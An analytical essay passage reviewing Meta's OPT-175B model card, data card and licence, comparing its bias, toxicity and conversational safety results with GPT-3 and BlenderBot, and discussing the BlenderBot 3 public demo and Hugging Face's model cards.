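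Despite these gaps, OPT's data card identifies its sources more precisely than some of Meta's later documentation does. Meta's model card for Llama 4 (April 2025) names no datasets. It describes a mix of publicly available data, licensed data and information from Meta's own products, including public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with its AI assistant. The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, providers name large public datasets, list the most heavily scraped web domains, and describe data from users and the steps taken to respect copyright holders' opt-outs. OPT's data card would meet the requirement to name public datasets, but it does not mention opt-outs.

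## The model card: intended use, exclusions and limitations

The model card for OPT-175B is just over a page long and has three parts: model details, intended use, and a combined part on data, limitations and recommendations. The model details are mostly administrative. Zhang and colleagues give the developer, release date, version number (1.0.0), contact addresses and type of model. OPT-175B is a decoder-only transformer, a neural network that generates text one token at a time from the tokens before it. In the entry on training, they name the optimisation algorithm and refer readers to the data card and the body of the technical report. The entry's heading also includes fairness constraints, which they don't address.

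The card documents only OPT-175B, although the smaller models were the ones anyone could download. It mentions them only twice, in the entries on training and on the licence. The technical report also gives bias and toxicity results only for OPT-175B, although Zhang and colleagues write that they carried out "extensive evaluation of all released models at varying scales".

The model card lists the intended use of OPT-175B as research into language models, especially research on "Responsible AI", the industry's term for work on fairness, safety and social effects. The intended users are primarily researchers. Production use and real-world deployment are out of scope because OPT-175B, like similar models, has shortcomings that make it premature for commercial use.

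The card clearly rules out a company's customer service bot, but it gives less guidance on research in sensitive areas. According to Meta AI, researchers' proposals in the first months included predictions from clinical data and the moderation of online platforms. Both could count as research. In the body of the technical report, Zhang and colleagues warn that the model's factual errors could be particularly harmful in healthcare, but the card omits this warning.

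### The licence

The card links to a licence with more specific restrictions, reproduced in full in ScanCode LicenseDB's *OPT-175B License 2022*. The licence permits only noncommercial research. It prohibits using the model for commercial or production purposes, military purposes, nuclear technology, surveillance, or biometric processing such as face recognition, or in ways that break the law or infringe other people's rights. The same limits apply to modified versions of the model and to the text it generates.

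The licence's ban on surveillance explicitly covers research. A university group that studied OPT-175B as a surveillance tool could therefore fit the card's description of an intended user and still breach the licence, which would automatically end its right to use the model. One more sentence under out-of-scope uses would have made this clear.

The licence also has a disclaimer about "high-risk use", meaning any application where a failure could foreseeably lead to serious injury, discrimination, a violation of privacy, or severe damage to property or the environment. Meta doesn't forbid such uses outright, but users proceed at their own risk and agree to take precautions that keep people reasonably safe if the model fails. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a card's section on ethical considerations should identify especially fraught uses, so this material would have fitted their format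 well. Meta evidently wanted to keep the bans on military, surveillance and biometric uses, because it repeated them in the *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, the 2023 licence for its next family of language models.

### What the card leaves out

OPT's card lacks four of the nine sections in Mitchell and colleagues' format: factors, metrics, quantitative analyses and ethical considerations. Meta had already published a fuller card, written by its fundamental AI research group, FAIR, for another language model with 1.1 trillion parameters. That model is a "mixture of experts", which means that only some of its parameters are active for any given token. Eleven of OPT's 19 authors worked on the 2021 paper about it.

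| Section of the format | OPT-175B's card | FAIR's earlier card |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | None | Bias by gender, profession, race and religion |
| Metrics | None | Prediction of unseen text; results with and without worked examples; results after further training |
| Evaluation data | Reasons for choosing the tests, but not their names | A description of each dataset |
| Training data | Chosen for "breadth and availability"; see the data card | Six sources, with the size of each |
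| Quantitative analyses | None | One finding in words: stereotype scores get worse as models grow |
| Ethical considerations | None | Brief remarks on bias and privacy |

FAIR's card is more useful than OPT's, even for readers interested in OPT. For example, it lists BookCorpus at 4 GB and CC-Stories at 31 GB. If OPT's copies were the same size, the two made up about 4% of OPT's corpus. FAIR's card contains little about privacy, however, and reports no special considerations beyond Meta's standard procedures.

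OPT's model card is an appendix to a paper that contains the test results, which may be why Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat them in the card. The card could have included them, though. Three months later, Meta AI released a chatbot built on OPT-175B, and Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) write in *BlenderBot 3* that they put a full breakdown of the chatbot's safety and bias results in its model card.

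### Stated limitations

In the card, Zhang and colleagues list bias, safety, "generation diversity" and hallucination as limitations. They add that the model is "not immune from the plethora of issues that plague modern large language models". They give no examples or figures but refer readers to the limitations section of the technical report, which is much more direct.

The limitation called "generation diversity" is that OPT-175B repeats itself and easily gets stuck in a loop. Picking each token at random according to its probability, instead of always taking the most likely one, makes loops less common but doesn't eliminate them. In one sample conversation, the model plays the Statue of Liberty and starts giving a series of answers that begin with "I like". The model also hallucinates, meaning that it makes false statements. Zhang and colleagues expect that letting it retrieve documents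 would reduce these.

"OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models" reports that the model has "a high propensity to generate toxic language and reinforce harmful stereotypes", even after fairly innocuous prompts, and that adversarial prompts, which people write to provoke bad output, are "trivial to find". The model card mentions safety problems but not how easily they appear.

The card does not mention that OPT-175B responds poorly to direct instructions and questions, a limitation that a new user would probably notice within minutes. Given an instruction, the model tends to write a dialogue that starts with that instruction instead of carrying it out.

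Zhang and colleagues cite 13 earlier papers on reducing toxicity and bias but applied none of the methods, because their main goal was to replicate GPT-3. This is a sensible choice for a research model, since scientists who study the raw effects of pretraining need a model without such changes. But it complicates the comparison with GPT-3, which Zhang and colleagues tested through OpenAI's paid interface. They suspected that OpenAI had added safety controls there, and if so, they were comparing an unmodified model with a partly protected one. The card doesn't mention the decision to apply no mitigations, although Mitchell and colleagues' format includes a question about them.

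### Bias and toxicity results

Zhang and colleagues compared OPT-175B mainly with Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model available through OpenAI's interface.

| Test | Better score | OPT-175B | Davinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, overall | Lower | 69.5 | 67.2 |
| StereoSet, stereotype score | Lower | 59.9 | 60.8 |
| StereoSet, language score | Higher | 74.8 | 77.6 |
| StereoSet, combined score | Higher | 60.0 | 60.8 |
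| Hate speech detection, no examples | Higher | .667 | .628 |
| Hate speech detection, several examples, yes/no | Higher | .759 | .354 |
| Hate speech detection, several examples, yes/no/neither | Higher | .812 | .672 |

CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, so 50 would mean no overall preference. OPT-175B did worse than Davinci in seven of nine categories, with the largest gap on race (68.6 against 64.7). The two tied on disability, and OPT-175B did better on religion (68.6 against 73.3).

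StereoSet also measures whether a model prefers stereotypes, but combines this with a check on whether it prefers meaningful text to nonsense. If L is the language score and S the stereotype score, the combined score is

L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

For OPT-175B this gives 74.8 × 40.1 / 50, or 60.0. Its combined score is slightly lower than Davinci's only because its language score is lower, as it was marginally less stereotyped. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet thus give opposite results on which model is more biased. The differences are small and Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the safest reading is that OPT-175B is about as biased as GPT-3.

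Neither set of results quite provides what Mitchell and colleagues wanted. A score for "religion" pools stereotypes about every religion in the test, so it can't show whether the model is much more biased against one religion than the others. There are also no results for combinations such as race and gender.

OPT-175B had a higher toxicity rate than either Davinci or Google's PaLM when tested on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings. Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 random prompts from the collection and had the model write 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each. They grouped the prompts by toxicity and averaged the estimated probability that a continuation was toxic. All three models produced more toxic text as the prompts became more toxic.

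OPT-175B was also better than Davinci at recognising hate speech. The models read English statements and judged whether they were racist or sexist. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged statements that were hateful with the share of hateful statements that the model flagged. The score of .667 may not reflect skill, because a model that always answered "yes" would get the same score if half the statements were hateful, and Zhang and colleagues don't report what share were hateful. The scores with several examples are better evidence of skill.

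Zhang and colleagues attribute the model's toxicity to the Reddit text in its training data, and suspect that the same text helped it detect hate speech. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. A test would require training otherwise identical models with and without the Reddit text, which is expensive at 175 billion parameters but feasible at the smaller sizes. The Reddit text is a less convincing explanation for the CrowS-Pairs result, because StereoSet shows no such increase in stereotyping.

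*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), an outside evaluation known as HELM, later tested OPT-175B and 29 other models under common conditions, measuring toxicity, bias, robustness and calibration as well as accuracy. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found that HELM's toxicity rankings changed when the same outputs were rescored with an updated version of the toxicity scorer, less than six months after HELM's launch. The share of outputs counted as toxic changed by 0.018 on average, and the least toxic models were hardly affected. A toxicity figure for OPT-175B is therefore comparable with another model's only if both come from the same version of the scorer.

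### Safety in conversation

Zhang and colleagues also tested how often OPT-175B gave unsafe replies in conversation, using prompts at four levels of difficulty. Shuster and colleagues repeated the test in August 2022, this time with prompts that included instructions for acting as a chatbot. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies.

| Model | Safe | Realistic | Unsafe | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
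| OPT-175B, May | 3.3 | 26.1 | 56.7 | 28.3 |
| Reddit 2.7B, May | 30.0 | 26.1 | 45.0 | 43.9 |
| BlenderBot 1, May | 2.8 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 19.4 |
| OPT-175B without examples, August | 5.0 | 12.8 | 38.9 | 22.2 |
| OPT-175B with examples, August | 6.7 | 13.9 | 28.3 | 30.0 |
| BlenderBot 3 (175B), August | 1.1 | 4.4 | 21.7 | 27.8 |

BlenderBot 1 is an earlier Meta chatbot with further training on selected conversations, and Reddit 2.7B is the same kind of model without that training. In the "Unsafe" setting, OPT-175B gave unsafe replies more than twice as often as BlenderBot 1. It also did somewhat worse on a test of whether a model can recover after an offensive remark, for example by apologising.

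The August results show how much the wording of the prompt matters. OPT-175B hadn't changed, but its rate in the "Unsafe" setting fell from 56.7% to 38.9%, and to 28.3% with worked examples. BlenderBot 1 scored 26.1% in August, close to its earlier 25.0%, so a change in scoring probably doesn't explain the drop. The adversarial rate, however, rose with the examples.

### BlenderBot 3

In early August 2022, Meta AI put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. Shuster and colleagues had built its largest version by training OPT-175B further on about four million examples, mostly conversations and question-answering tasks. Four of OPT's authors worked on the chatbot, which could search the web and remember earlier parts of a conversation.

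Meta AI used a separate classifier and a list of keywords to check each reply before the user saw it, and if either flagged the reply, the chatbot changed the subject. The same checks ran on the user's messages. For topics such as self-harm and COVID-19, the chatbot gave prewritten answers. Users could report bad replies. They also had to agree that the demo was for "research and entertainment purposes only" and that they would not deliberately provoke offensive statements (Meta AI, 2022).

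The safeguards didn't catch all offensive output. Fortune (2022) described a screenshot in which the chatbot appeared to call Jews "overrepresented among America's super rich". *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (Meyer, 2022) reports that the offensive output began almost as soon as the demo opened.

Shuster and colleagues report that users flagged 0.16% of the large version's messages (about 15 of 9,197) as rude or inappropriate in an early trial. But users gave feedback of any kind on only about 7% of messages, and they flagged roughly 2.3% of those. The model was considerably worse without the outer filters. When the researchers gave it hateful statements to respond to, a safety classifier marked 42.6% of its replies as offensive, compared with 69.8% for OPT-175B without examples and 6.5% for BlenderBot 1.

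The BlenderBot 3 demo is hard to reconcile with the card's exclusion of "real-world deployments". Shuster and colleagues call the chatbot "a deployed conversational agent" in their paper's title and describe conversations with members of the public as perhaps the best test of safety. Entertainment isn't among the card's intended uses either.

Meta AI still had a reasonable case for the demo. BlenderBot 3 was a modified model with safeguards, and its developers wanted conversations for research, which they planned to publish with identifying details removed. In Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Joelle Pineau, who ran the company's fundamental AI research, argued that public demos are needed to close the gap between current chatbots and ones fit for production. The demo is also compatible with the limitations section of the OPT report, where Zhang and colleagues write that future uses may need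 mitigations "especially before any real world deployment". But the card excludes deployment, with no exception for models that have mitigations. This inconsistency had no legal consequence, because Meta owned the model and needed no licence. It does suggest that the exclusion was meant for the unmodified model, which the card should have specified.

### The Hugging Face cards

Hugging Face's unofficial card for OPT-66B quotes the limitations from Meta AI's card, but the quotation stops just before the sentence about the noncommercial licence. Its section on intended uses covers text generation and further training but does not list production or deployment as out of scope.

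The page for the 30-billion-parameter model also listed the wrong licence at first. It gave the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. Hugging Face corrected it after a user pointed this out in a thread on its forum, *Facebook/opt-30b license*.

Hugging Face is blunter about bias than Meta AI. Its staff write that the model is "strongly biased" because of unfiltered internet text, and attribute this claim to Meta AI's card, which does not contain it. In their examples, OPT-66B completed "The woman worked as a" with supervisor, social worker, cashier, teacher and maid. For a man, it gave school bus driver, bartender, cashier, teacher and "professional at a range". Five completions each are far too few to measure bias, and two of the jobs appear in both lists, but the examples show readers what kind of bias to look for.

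Hugging Face's staff also warn that the bias will carry over to every fine-tuned version of the model. Tests of BlenderBot 3, which was fine-tuned from OPT-175B, offer some support for this. Shuster and colleagues put pairs of terms for different groups, such as two nationalities, into the same sentences and counted how often the model treated them significantly differently. On average, it did so for 73% of pairs with OPT-175B and 74% with BlenderBot 3.
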